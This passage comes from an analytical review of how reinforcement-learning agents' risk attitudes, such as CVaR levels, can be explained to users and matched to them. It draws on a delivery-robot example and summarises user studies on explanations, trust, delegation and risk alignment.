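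The averages show the customer how much the agent gives up on average by being cautious, and the tail values show why it does so. The choice is not close, because the setting would have to be five times higher to reach the switching level of 0.5.

A distributional agent can supply the averages and tail values from its own estimates with almost no extra computation. Any other agent has to estimate them from simulations. After 1,000 simulated trips by the short route, the typical error would be about 0.3 for the average and 2.8 for the CVaR. Estimating the CVaR as precisely as the average would take 100 times as many trips, but 1,000 are enough to justify the choice because the two routes differ by 16 points in the tail.

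In this example, the program can find the switching level without further simulation. It sorts the returns it already has and, for each possible fraction, averages that worst fraction of them. The result is rough because the switching level is ten times the estimated accident rate, so any error in that rate is also multiplied by ten. With 1,000 trips, the 95% interval would run from about 0.36 to 0.64, so reporting "about half" would be more honest than reporting "0.50".

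Finding the switching level can take a lot of computation in longer tasks. A robot with a different α would also make different choices later in the episode, so the program needs a policy for every level it considers. A risk-conditioned policy can provide these, but each level requires new simulations. An agent trained at a single level would need retraining for each of the others.

There may also be more than one switching level if both options are risky. Suppose route A returns −10 on a tenth of trips and 10 on the rest. Route B returns 0 on a tenth of trips, 5 on four tenths and 14 on half. A robot that maximises CVaR prefers B when α is below 0.3, A when it is between 0.3 and 0.75, and B again above that. A very cautious robot and a neutral one would both take B, while a moderately cautious one would take A. Explaining the very cautious robot's choice by giving only the nearest switching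 level, 0.3, would lead readers to think that every bolder robot takes A.

The comparison also has to use the alternative the user had in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied agents that follow explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans. It found that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones, and that people who received them rated their own understanding higher. The paper recommends letting users name the alternative, because contrasting the choice with something the user never expected does not answer the user's question.

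### What the agent expected

A simulation shows what would happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) gives an example from blackjack. An agent trained on a small, fixed set of past games looked cautious because it stopped drawing cards early, but it did so because it overestimated its chance of going over 21.

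A belief map records how often the agent expects to visit each future situation after an action. The program updates the map alongside the agent's value estimates, using the same learning rule. If both start at zero and the values are stored in a table, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards gives exactly the agent's value for the action. The program has to build the map during training because two different futures can have the same value, so the value alone doesn't show which one the agent expected. With neural networks, this exact match is no longer guaranteed, but the method still worked well in experiments.

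Suppose a risk-neutral delivery robot wrongly expects an accident on 20% of short trips. It values the short route at 2, so it takes the long one. A simulation with the true accident rate of 5% would show an average return of 8 for the short route and 6 for the long one, and a customer might attribute the robot's choice to caution. A belief map would reveal the robot's 20% estimate. But the map could not generally provide the tail values, because it stores expected visits rather than whole return distributions.

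The opposite error makes a dangerous option look safe. If an agent's data happens to contain no crashes, as it could for the simulated car in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, even the worst tenth of outcomes will look perfectly safe in its explanation.

### Locating the danger

The customer learns from the three-part answer how bad the short route can be, but not which situations are dangerous. In *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, Davoodi and Komeili (2021) find dangerous situations in a log of an agent's experience.

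Their program merges similar situations into the nodes of a graph and draws an arrow between two nodes wherever the log contains a move from one to the other. It marks nodes containing a fatal failure, such as a fall, as risky. It then also marks as risky any node whose arrows all lead to risky nodes, and repeats this step until it finds no more. To explain the current situation, it collects the nodes within a few steps and fits a linear model that separates the risky ones from the safe ones. The model's weights show which features would bring the agent closer to failure if they increased.

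The graph for a simulated two-legged walker had about 150,000 nodes, about 900 of them risky. In one situation, the angle and speed of the front leg's hip joint had the largest useful weights, since increasing them would make the robot fall on its face. The graph also prevented a false alarm in a gridworld with lava behind a wall, because it contained no path to the lava within ten steps. LIME, a general explanation method that tests how small changes to the input affect the result, placed the danger to the agent's right, although the wall made that move impossible.

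Davoodi and Komeili did not test these explanations on users. The results also depend on how coarsely the program merges situations. If it merges too few, every situation in a failed run appears certain to end in failure, because the log contains no other path from it.

The rule for marking nodes works poorly for the delivery robot. The short route can lead to a delivery as well as an accident, so the program would not mark its entrance as risky, even if the accident rate were 95%. For hospital data, the researchers used a graded score based on how often patients died. On the short route, this score would settle at the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22, which a user could easily mistake for a 22% chance of an accident.

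*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) combines estimates for single situations with a map of the whole policy. One estimator predicts the agent's future reward, and another predicts the future cost of its safety violations. The map groups similar situations into nodes, each showing an English label and both estimates. Arrows between nodes show the agent's actions and their probabilities. If a separate safety policy can take over from the agent, each arrow also shows which policy usually decides.

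To test this, the researchers had 270 people watch a simulated agent navigate around obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Participants predicted what the agent would do in a risky situation, explained why, and said whether it would reach its goal. They also picked the safer of two agents. The last column averages the results for three safety mechanisms.

| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, protected agents | Picked the safer agent |
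|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70% |
| Map only | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81% |

The map seems to account for most of the full system's benefit. For protected agents, the full system led to only ten more correct answers out of 270 than the map alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For one safety mechanism, the map-only group's score is 40.2%, but it would have to be about 68% to produce the average of 73.7%. The error in the risk estimates is below 33.5% according to the introduction, but ranges from 33% to 63% in the detailed results.

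xSRL's risk estimate is an expected cost, so it has the same gap as the comparisons of averages. If each accident costs 1, a 5% chance of one accident and a 1% chance of five accidents both give 0.05, although the second has a much worse extreme. The arrow labels would not help with an agent trained on CVaR either, because its caution is part of its only policy.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses decision trees to explain a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. Some trees sort situations into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe, and others show why the shield forbids particular actions. Like the records of the hedging agent's safety layer, these trees explain the shield's interventions but not the agent's own caution.

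### Showing behaviour in clips

According to *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), previous research found that numerical rewards and costs overwhelmed people when the agent's policy was complex. Researchers have therefore shown people examples of behaviour instead.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search for clips of an agent's behavior. A user chooses from drop-down menus how the clip should start and end, and what condition should hold in between. On a simulated highway, someone could ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The program translates the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded runs.

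In a first study, 40 people without special training were asked to match requests with clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% of the answers were correct, compared with 25% for guessing. In a second study, 13 graduate students tried to find out what made a simulated car suddenly start trying to hit other cars. Four of the eight who searched for clips with ASQ-IT found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that looks for important moments. These groups are too small for firm conclusions.

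HIGHLIGHTS tended to select moments close to crashes, without always including what had led up to them. One participant who used it said of an earlier task that the "decision was based on what I saw most". Judging by frequency in this way would be a serious problem for explaining rare dangers. ASQ-IT shows up to four clips at a time, drawn at random from those that match the user's query. Four random clips of the short route would have an 81% chance of containing no accident, in which case such a viewer would think that accidents never happened. If the four clips were chosen for their importance instead, they might all show an accident, and the viewer would think that accidents always happened.

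One remedy would be to show twenty small clips of the short route at once, including one with an accident, and to state the accident rate in the caption. If accidents happened on one trip in 1,000, only the caption would be practical.

A cautious agent's recordings also lack examples of the risky options it avoids. If the delivery robot always takes the long route, there are no recordings of the short one to show a customer who asks to see it. ASQ-IT leaves requests for "risky" behaviour to future work.

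Simulation can show what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, which simulates the agent taking its second-best action and then following its policy for seven steps. A video shows this alternative alongside what the agent actually did.

In the main study, 115 participants watched simulated cars and judged which of two rewards, such as those for speed and for changing lanes, each car valued more. They were right 42% of the time with the videos, 45% with bar charts of the expected reward from each source, and 64% with both. A second study with 49 people gave similar results, but 26 of the participants ranked the combination last. People's preferences can therefore be a poor guide to which explanations help them, and van der Waa and colleagues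 measured only preferences. The result also suggests pairing a clip of the robot's short route with the three-part answer, although no one has tried this.

Forcing a single action may not show the real alternative, because the agent can go back to its original plan right afterwards. When COViz selected moments by the difference in value between two actions, the car usually returned to its original path at once, and the two futures looked almost the same. A cautious delivery robot might likewise turn round soon after entering the short route. The clip would then show a pointless detour instead of the danger the robot was avoiding. To prevent this, the simulation has to keep the robot on the short route until the end.

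### One situation at two risk levels

A customer may also want to know what the risk setting changes. *I Don't Think So* (2021) presents a method for comparing two agents that could be adapted to show this. The program runs one agent until it reaches a situation where the other would act differently. It then follows each agent separately for a set number of steps and shows both results side by side. In experiments, these comparisons helped people identify the better agent when there was one. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same procedure to collect disagreements and compare their outcomes.

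A designer could use one risk-conditioned policy as both agents by running it at α = 0.1 (cautious) and α = 1 (risk-neutral). Nobody has tested this on users, and the choice of clips would again matter, so a fair display would need to show the whole set of pairs. In 19 of 20 pairs, both delivery robots would succeed and the neutral one would earn 4 points more, which would make caution look wasteful. Caution would look obviously right only in the remaining pair, where the neutral robot would have an accident.

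The results also depend on which setting the program runs first. After each comparison, the program returns control to the first agent and continues from there. If that agent is the cautious one, the program never searches for disagreements further along the short route. Running it once from each setting would avoid this.

### Can people identify what an agent is trying to do?

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (October 2025), Towers, Du and colleagues tested whether explanations help people recognise an agent's goal. They trained agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred participants saw four kinds of explanation and tried to identify the agent's goal each time. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

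| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Participants beat guessing for all four goals only with the video. With the reward forecast, they did well only for losing a life (50.5%), because that was the only goal with negative rewards. For the other three, they did little better than chance.

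They were also overconfident. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time. Their ratings of how well they understood the explanations also did not reflect their accuracy, so studies that rely only on whether people say an explanation helped may be misleading.

Risk levels may be harder to identify than these goals. Two agents with different risk levels can have the same reward function and behave identically in most situations. People may also start with assumptions about an agent's goals. With the next-action descriptions, participants chose survival in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100. If users generally expect agents to protect themselves, a risk-neutral agent could look cautious to them.

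No published study appears to have tested an explanation of a CVaR level on users. A test could follow the same design, with agents that share a reward function but have different risk levels. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) provides five suitable tasks in which the best action on average differs from the best action under CVaR, including a grid with a risky shortcut.

Participants should then predict the agent's choice in a new situation. For example, they could say whether the delivery robot at α = 0.1 would still take the long route if only one short trip in 200 ended in an accident. It would not, because the short route's CVaR would rise to 8. A person who had learned only that the robot avoids risk would probably get this wrong.

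## Do people recognise and share an agent's risk attitude?

People can tell a bold machine from a cautious one by watching it, at least when the difference is large. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, with 400 online participants and a simulated drone that searched for targets. In each round, the drone flew to one of two places, which differed in weather and number of targets. A capable drone always succeeded in clear weather and 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. A weak one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms.

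The drones maximised exponential utility, with a parameter of 0.8 for the cautious ones and −0.2 for the bold ones. These settings lead to very different choices when a drone can either take 3 points for certain or gamble on winning 10 or nothing. A risk-neutral drone gambles if its chance of winning is above 30%. The cautious drone needs a chance of at least 91%, and the bold one only 13%.

Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the drone chose the riskier option to find more targets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.66 for bold drones and 0.42 for cautious ones. The difference is statistically clear, but both averages are near the middle of the scale, although the drones were nearly opposites. Such ratings can show which of two drones is bolder, but not how bold either is.

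At the end, participants picked one of four descriptions of their drone. Half had been told that another person was choosing the locations, although the same software chose them for everyone. The "attitude" columns below count an answer as correct if the risk attitude was right, even if the capability was wrong.

| Drone | Told it was a robot: type right | Attitude right | Told it was a person: type right | Attitude right |
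|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, bold | 65% | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Capable, cautious | 57.5% | 67.5% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Weak, bold | 70% | 82.5% | 65% | 92.5% |
| Weak, cautious | 52.5% | 75% | 25% | 77.5% |

Guessing would get the type right 25% of the time and the attitude 50%. (The percentages fit 40 people per drone, although 200 people in each half would make 50.)

The weak, cautious drone caused the most confusion, mainly about its capability. It usually flew to the safer place, where it often succeeded, so many people thought it was both capable and careful. More than half of those who believed a person was in control made this mistake. The delivery robot could mislead its owner in the same way, because if it always takes the long route, nobody finds out how badly it drives on the short one.

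Participants also expected the attitude to carry over to other tasks. They judged the same drone at mapping and fire-fighting, without seeing any results. Their risk ratings changed by an average of 0.16 between searching and fire-fighting, which both offered a safer and a riskier option, and by 0.22 between searching and mapping, which offered no such choice. The assumption was fair for these drones, but a learned agent may be cautious in one task and neutral in another.

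Each participant saw only one drone, so they had nothing to compare it with. A side-by-side test might give better results, though it would be less like owning a single robot.

### Handing over control

In every search round, participants could let the drone decide or give up 3 points to choose the location themselves. Xie and colleagues used logistic regression to model the odds of delegating in this task and of similar decisions in the other two. Participants who wanted the safer location were less likely to delegate to a drone they saw as bolder (coefficient −1.80). Those who wanted the riskier one were more likely to, because an interaction term of 3.99 (standard error 0.47) raised the coefficient to +2.19. If a drone's boldness rating rises from 0.42 to 0.66, the odds of delegation fall by about 35% in the first group and rise by about 69% in the second. Leaving the attitude ratings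 out of the model worsened its fit about twice as much as leaving out the capability ratings.

People may leave a drone in control when it shares their attitude to risk because giving up 3 points to take over is a waste if the drone is going to the same place anyway. This explanation is simpler than that they trust machines that share their attitude. The interaction also mixes different kinds of preference. In the mapping task, it reflects whether a participant preferred an accurate map to a wide one, which has nothing to do with risk.

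Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied trust itself, first in simulation and then with people. A person searches a series of sites for threats, and a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle prevents injury but takes time. The person and the robot each give health a weight w and time a weight 1 − w. Meeting a threat unprotected costs 10w, and using the vehicle costs 10(1 − w), so the vehicle is worth using when the probability of a threat is above

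(1 − w)/w.

This threshold is 43% at w = 0.7 and 100% at w = 0.5, so a robot with w = 0.5 never recommends the vehicle.

Suppose a person whose weight w is 0.7 works with a robot whose w is 0.5. A scan of each site usually puts the threat probability near 90% if there is a threat and near 10% if there is none. The two therefore disagree mainly at sites with a threat. Such sites made up 30% of the total in the low-danger simulation and 70% in the high-danger one. The simulated person's trust rose when a recommendation turned out at least as well as the alternative, judged by the person's own weights, and fell otherwise. Mismatched weights therefore reduced trust only slightly when danger was low but a lot when it was high.

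Trust could also be low when the weights matched. If both partners were extremely cautious, the robot kept recommending the vehicle, which looked like a waste of time at every site without a threat. The delivery robot's owner might react the same way, even after agreeing to a cautious setting, because the short route usually turns out better.

The simulation assumes a particular model of trust, so its results needed to be tested on people. In the user study, 24 students each completed three missions of 40 sites with three robots. One robot assumed the participant shared its weights. Another learned the participant's weights but still based its recommendations on its own. The third learned the participant's weights and adopted them.

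| Robot | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed (of 40) | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 38.2 |
| Learned, kept its own weights | 0.45 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Learned and adopted the weights | 0.65 | 35.6 | 31.1 |

The team's measured performance did not differ significantly between robots, probably because participants could see the scan results and made similar choices whatever the robot recommended. However, participants felt they performed better with the third robot.

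Every mission had threats at 23 of the 40 sites, a high level of danger, so only the simulation supports the claim that mismatch matters less when danger is low. In the model, w measures how bad an injury is compared with a delay, and both partners prefer the action with the best average result, although Bhat and colleagues call people with a high w risk-averse. The study is good evidence that people trust a robot that shares their priorities, but a robot with the same priorities and a different α might affect trust differently.

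A robot can also be wrong about its partner's attitude to risk. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a study of robots that assumed, rightly or wrongly, that their partner was cautious or bold. In simulated trials, a wrong assumption could lead the team to take more risks with a cautious partner and fewer with a bold one.

### Do people choose as a CVaR agent would?

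An owner may expect the delivery robot to weigh risks as people do. Prospect theory, the best-known description of how people do this, changes the ordinary average in two ways. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory for robots that have to predict human choices.

The first change is to the value of each outcome R, which counts as a gain or a loss:

v(R) = Rᵃ for gains and −λ(−R)ᵇ for losses.

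If λ is above 1, losses hurt more than equal gains please. Exponents a and b below 1 make each extra point matter less as the amounts grow. The second change replaces each probability p with a weight. In the simplest cases, this is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less.

For example, a person with a = b = 1, λ = 2 and γ = 0.7 treats the 5% chance of an accident as about 11%, and the 95% chance of a delivery as about 86%. The short route is then worth roughly 0.86 × 10 − 0.11 × 60, or 2, so this person takes the long route. A robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.25 gives the short route the same value and makes the same choice.

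The two differ over long shots. Offered a certain 6 or a 5% chance of 100, the same person values the gamble at about 11 and takes it, although it averages only 5. A CVaR agent would take the certain 6, because a gamble's CVaR is never higher than its average. An owner who avoids accidents but buys lottery tickets may therefore agree with a cautious robot about accident risks but find it timid about long shots.

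Kwon and colleagues tested prospect theory against a model in which people usually choose the option with the best average. In one task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower always earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed four times out of five, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower, and the ten people in the laboratory chose it in 75% of trials. A robot that used prospect theory to anticipate this choice got in their way less, and the pair finished sooner.

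This shows that people are not risk-neutral, but the stable tower scores only 1 point less on average, so any CVaR agent with α below about 0.99 would build it too. The study did not compare prospect theory with CVaR. Prospect theory also has more parameters than the simpler model, so it can overfit when data is scarce, as the paper acknowledges.

Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) did make that comparison in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*. They asked 82 people to imagine working as grocery shoppers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants chose between three routes to the milk, which took 5, 10 or 20 minutes. The faster routes passed more people who might be infected and might cough. Each participant made nine such choices, which varied in the number of sick people, how sick they were and the chance of being coughed at.

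The paper concludes that prospect theory describes these choices better than CVaR does, but its scoring made any other ranking impossible. Suresh and colleagues worked out three sets of predicted choices, for someone who follows the average risk, someone risk-averse and someone insensitive to risk. They then measured how far each participant's choices deviated from each set:

| Model | Score | Average |
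|---|---|---|
| Average risk | deviation from the first set | 0.40 |
| CVaR | smaller of the deviations from the first two sets | 0.30 |
| Prospect theory | smallest of all three deviations | 0.20 |

A participant with deviations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 scores 0.3 for both CVaR and prospect theory. If the last deviation is 0.2 instead, only the prospect theory score improves. Prospect theory can never score worse than CVaR, because it can imitate all three kinds of person, and a model that can imitate more kinds of people will always fit past choices at least as well. On their own, the risk-averse and risk-insensitive predictions each missed by about 0.3. The data do suggest that people vary, and that following the average risk describes them worst.

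A fairer test fits each model to some choices and then predicts others. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, did this with 267 people, who each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then did the same for 13 new pairs. An ordinary expected-utility model, fitted to each person's first set of choices, correctly predicted 75% of the second set. Prospect theory gave similar results, even though some of the questions came from a classic test that expected utility often fails. The comparison did not include CVaR, so we can't yet tell from these studies whether it predicts people's choices any worse.

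### Do people know their own attitude?

After the shopping task, participants answered eight questions about risk, such as whether taking risks makes life more fun. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers and the riskiness of their chosen routes both averaged about 0.6. But individual answers and choices were unrelated (p = 0.936), so asking owners about risk may not be a good way to match a robot to their attitude.

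This result has several limitations. The riskier routes were also faster, so a cautious person in a hurry could look bold. The questions were about life in general, the choices were hypothetical, and most of the participants were young engineers.

Ellis and Huang gave people a better chance to explain themselves by having them write instructions, after their first 13 choices, for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. Some of the payments depended on how well the agent did. The researchers then gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, different information about each person and compared its predictions with that person's second set of choices.

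| Information given to the model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's first 13 choices | 74% |
| A description written by AI from those choices | 73% |

The gap between instructions and choices is statistically significant but is less than half a question out of 13. More surprisingly, two well-chosen lottery choices were as informative as everything a person had written. The AI-written descriptions show that the information can be put into words. People tended to write about the "highest" payment and the "chance" of getting it, whereas the AI wrote about "expected value".

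Participants also decided whether an agent should use their instructions or their past choices. Among those for whom the decision made a difference, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour may not show what they want from a machine. In a 2018 experiment, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues had 15 students drive in a simulator and later return as passengers in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles. One style was copied from the student's own driving, though the student wasn't told this. The other three were an aggressive style, a defensive style and one copied from another student.

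Overall, students preferred a more defensive style than their own, although the difference was significant on only two of the four driving tasks. Yet on each task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they *thought* was closest to their own. Between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style. One student complained that the car left too much room when changing lanes, without realising that it was copying the student's own driving.

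This experiment tested only four driving styles on 15 people, so it can't establish how cautious a car should be. But it does show that "matching the user" has at least two meanings, matching how people drive and matching how they think they drive. A car that copied these students' driving would often have been too aggressive for them as passengers, while many of them would have thought the defensive car drove just like they do.

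### Reading about an agent or practising with it

If people learn an agent's attitude only roughly by watching it, a designer might describe it to them in writing. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared written information with practice in a surveillance game. Each of the 60 participants flew one aircraft, and an AI teammate flew another. Either aircraft could identify a target from a safe distance, but it had to fly within range of the target's weapons to identify those weapons. The AI's aircraft was tougher, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work.

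Twenty people read a six-page document about the AI, 20 had a practice round with it, and 20 got neither. All of them then played four rounds of four minutes each.

| Preparation | Average score per round | Quiz on the AI's behaviour (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,275 | 1.50 |
| Document | 1,287 | 1.85 |
| Practice | 1,295 | 1.84 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups played differently. Those who had read the document were the quickest to give the AI the dangerous work, and many of them left all the weapons to it. The AI could not finish alone in time to earn the large bonus for completing the round early, so these players typically scored around 1,300. The best players took some risks themselves and scored more.

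Those who had practised were more willing to let the AI set its own priorities. Eight of them said that this automatic mode worked well, compared with two people in the other groups. Some of the others avoided it because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment when points were at stake. However, those who had practised also reported more effort and frustration.

The automatic mode is the part of the game closest to a risk setting. The AI calculated a risk level from its remaining health and the number of hostile targets nearby, then decided whether to go after weapons. The document explained the formula, but most participants found it too complex to use during play. They found it more useful to know how the AI chose its next target and what it could do better than them.

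A manual for the delivery robot would probably have the same problem if it said only "CVaR at α = 0.1". A more useful manual would turn the setting into a prediction that an owner could use without knowing what CVaR is: "The robot takes the short route only if fewer than one trip in 100 ends in an accident." At that accident rate, the short route's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 6, the same as the value of the long route.

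Practice would teach the owner what the robot usually does, but a few trips, like a few video clips, may include no accident. The accident rate therefore has to come from a document or a display, and practice can then show what the rule looks like on the road. Bowers and colleagues also recommend combining documents with practice, though they did not test the combination, and their users worked with an AI that followed fixed, hand-written rules rather than a learned policy.

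Their results also raise a concern about any written statement of risk. The document was meant to teach people about the AI, but it seems to have made them more cautious themselves. A warning that the delivery robot avoids accidents could likewise change what its owner asks it to do.

### Agreeing with the choice or with the reasons

Two robots can make the same choice for different reasons. One delivery robot might take the long route to avoid accidents, and another because that route has a charging station. An owner who worries about accidents will be happy with both until the charging station closes and the second robot switches to the short route.

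Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, examined how much people care about this difference, though they studied moral values rather than risk attitudes. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for the family. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite.

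When participants chose whom they would ask for advice, they picked the third advisor 40% of the time, the one that matched on both counts 31% of the time and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. They may have valued a new perspective that still took their concerns seriously. But participants were never asked what they would have decided. This was inferred from the questionnaire, and the shopping study shows how badly a questionnaire can predict choices. So some participants may have picked the third advisor because it recommended what they already wanted to do.

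The preference did not last when participants considered the same advisors for new tasks without seeing what the advisors would say. The balance between the third advisor and the one that matched on both counts shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the latter, and no advisor was a clear favourite. Participants also became more reluctant to use any advisor as its role grew, turning down all three in 12% of cases when the task was to give advice, 27% when it was to draft a message and 38% when it was to act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, and the drafting tasks involved different situations. But the advice and action tasks used the same six situations, so the increase from 12% to 38% is hard to attribute to the subject matter. The delivery robot acts rather than just advising, so its owner may hesitate to rely on it even after learning that they agree about risk.

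## What is gained and lost when users can see or set the risk level?

A company that makes delivery robots can fix how cautious its robot is at the factory or let owners adjust it, and in either case it can choose whether to explain the setting. For example, it could fix the risk level α at 0.25 and explain this clearly in the manual, so that owners understand the robot's caution but can't change it. It could also give owners a slider without telling them what the settings mean.

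The main benefit is better delegation. The drone and threat-search experiments showed that people rely more on a machine that shares their attitude or priorities. But this benefit comes from matching the agent to its user, which a developer may have good reasons not to do.

### Should an agent copy its user's attitude?

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), which OpenAI helped to fund, discusses this question for AI agents in general, from travel assistants to self-driving cars. It contrasts two models of an agent. A proxy represents its user and should take the risks that the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developer sets the risk attitude or offers a few to choose from.

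Whether the tool or the proxy model fits better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious saver's adviser secretly stakes the whole pension on a long shot and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If the saver is cautious only as a strategy for having enough money, the saver has lost nothing, which favours the tool model. But if the saver minds the gamble itself, the adviser did something wrong even though the gamble paid off, which favours the proxy model.

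Autonomy is another reason for an agent to copy its user's attitude to risk. A developer who overrides that attitude for the user's own good is being paternalistic, and an assistant that arranges meetings in someone's name misrepresents them if it takes very different risks than they would.

One objection is that a person's attitude can defeat the person's own aims. A saver who picks the safe option for every single investment will almost certainly retire with less. Another is that some attitudes are unreasonable. Nobody should build a car that imitates a driver who goes 30 mph over the limit. A defender of copying can reply that the developer need only rule out the extremes, and Clatterbuck and colleagues list several such compromises, from the least developer control to the most:

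1. Copy the user's attitude completely.
2. Copy it, except where it is unreasonable.
3. Start from a default and move partway towards the user's attitude.
4. Use the typical attitude of the user's demographic group.
5. Offer a menu of agents with fixed attitudes.
6. Fix the attitude, but vary it with the task and the stakes.
7. Fix one attitude for everybody.

They lean towards the menu. Their reasons are partly moral and partly practical, since copying an attitude requires measuring it first.

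A developer who sets a default for strangers also has to decide whether to err toward caution or risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues for assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude until we know the person's own. In her example, a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken needs everyone's permission to set off without them, but not to repair them and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the argument for a cautious default counts only exposure to losses. A client whose financial planner is too timid also loses a chance of higher returns. Treating missed gains as less important than losses is already risk-averse, so the argument assumes part of its conclusion.

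The delivery robot shows the circularity. A risk-neutral owner who gets a cautious robot loses 2 points per trip on average. If an owner who cares about the worst tenth of trips gets a neutral robot, the score on those trips falls from 6 to −10. The second error looks eight times as large, but only because we measured it by the cautious owner's own standard. Both owners collect more points on average with the short route.

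### Can an agent learn the attitude from choices?

An agent could learn a user's risk attitude from data instead of assuming a formula, because no single theory of choice under risk describes everybody, or even one person at different times. The same people buy insurance and lottery tickets, for example. The agent could imitate the user's past behaviour, follow a description in the user's own words, or ask the user to choose between options and infer the attitude that explains the choices. Asking for choices has the advantage that people can often recognise what they want without being able to describe it, as with music.

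Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against using lottery questions to get such choices. They cite a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury in which people were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money. Different methods of measuring risk attitudes can even give opposite answers about which of two people is more cautious. Attitudes also vary between areas of life. In a large German survey, willingness to take risks in one area, such as driving, had a correlation of only about 0.5 with willingness in another, such as finance.

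Their alternative is a single question that asks users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The answer puts the user in one of five classes. A travel agent that used this method would send someone who answered 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answered 9 or 10 one hour before. It could then adjust to the user's behaviour in travel without applying those adjustments to other areas, such as investments.

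Newer evidence casts some doubt on this advice. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, past lottery choices were a better guide to new ones than written instructions were, while in the shopping study, general questions about risk failed to predict people's routes. The findings are compatible if lottery choices mainly predict other lottery choices. For a robot that faces the same kind of decision every day, past decisions of that kind are probably the best guide, with the general question as a starting point.

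Repeated choices raise a further difficulty. Many people would refuse one coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would accept 100 of them. Each toss gains $125 on average (the paper's figure of $250 is a slip), and the chance of losing money overall after 100 tosses is about 7%.

The owner of a delivery robot is in the same position. Over 250 trips a year, the long route returns 1,500 points, while the short route returns 2,000 on average and about 1,750 in the worst tenth of years. An owner who would refuse the short route for one trip might therefore accept it for a year. A robot that applied the owner's single-trip attitude to every trip would earn about 500 fewer points a year on average.

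### How a developer's risk attitude reaches the user

Users who keep full control of a decision can still end up with a risk level that someone else chose. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) measured this in an experiment with 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55. Participants divided a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on the portfolio's simulated performance. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their original choice.

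The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two recommendations. The aggressive one came from GPT-4 Turbo and put half of the money into two products, one high-risk and one very high-risk. The conservative one came from GPT-4o and put 10% into the same two. Both were leading models in spring 2024, when the experiment ran, and both worked from the same table of products. Participants knew only that an AI had made the recommendation, so the experiment compares the recommendations rather than the models.

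To measure the effect, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio p on a line between the conservative recommendation C and the aggressive one A:

position = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|².

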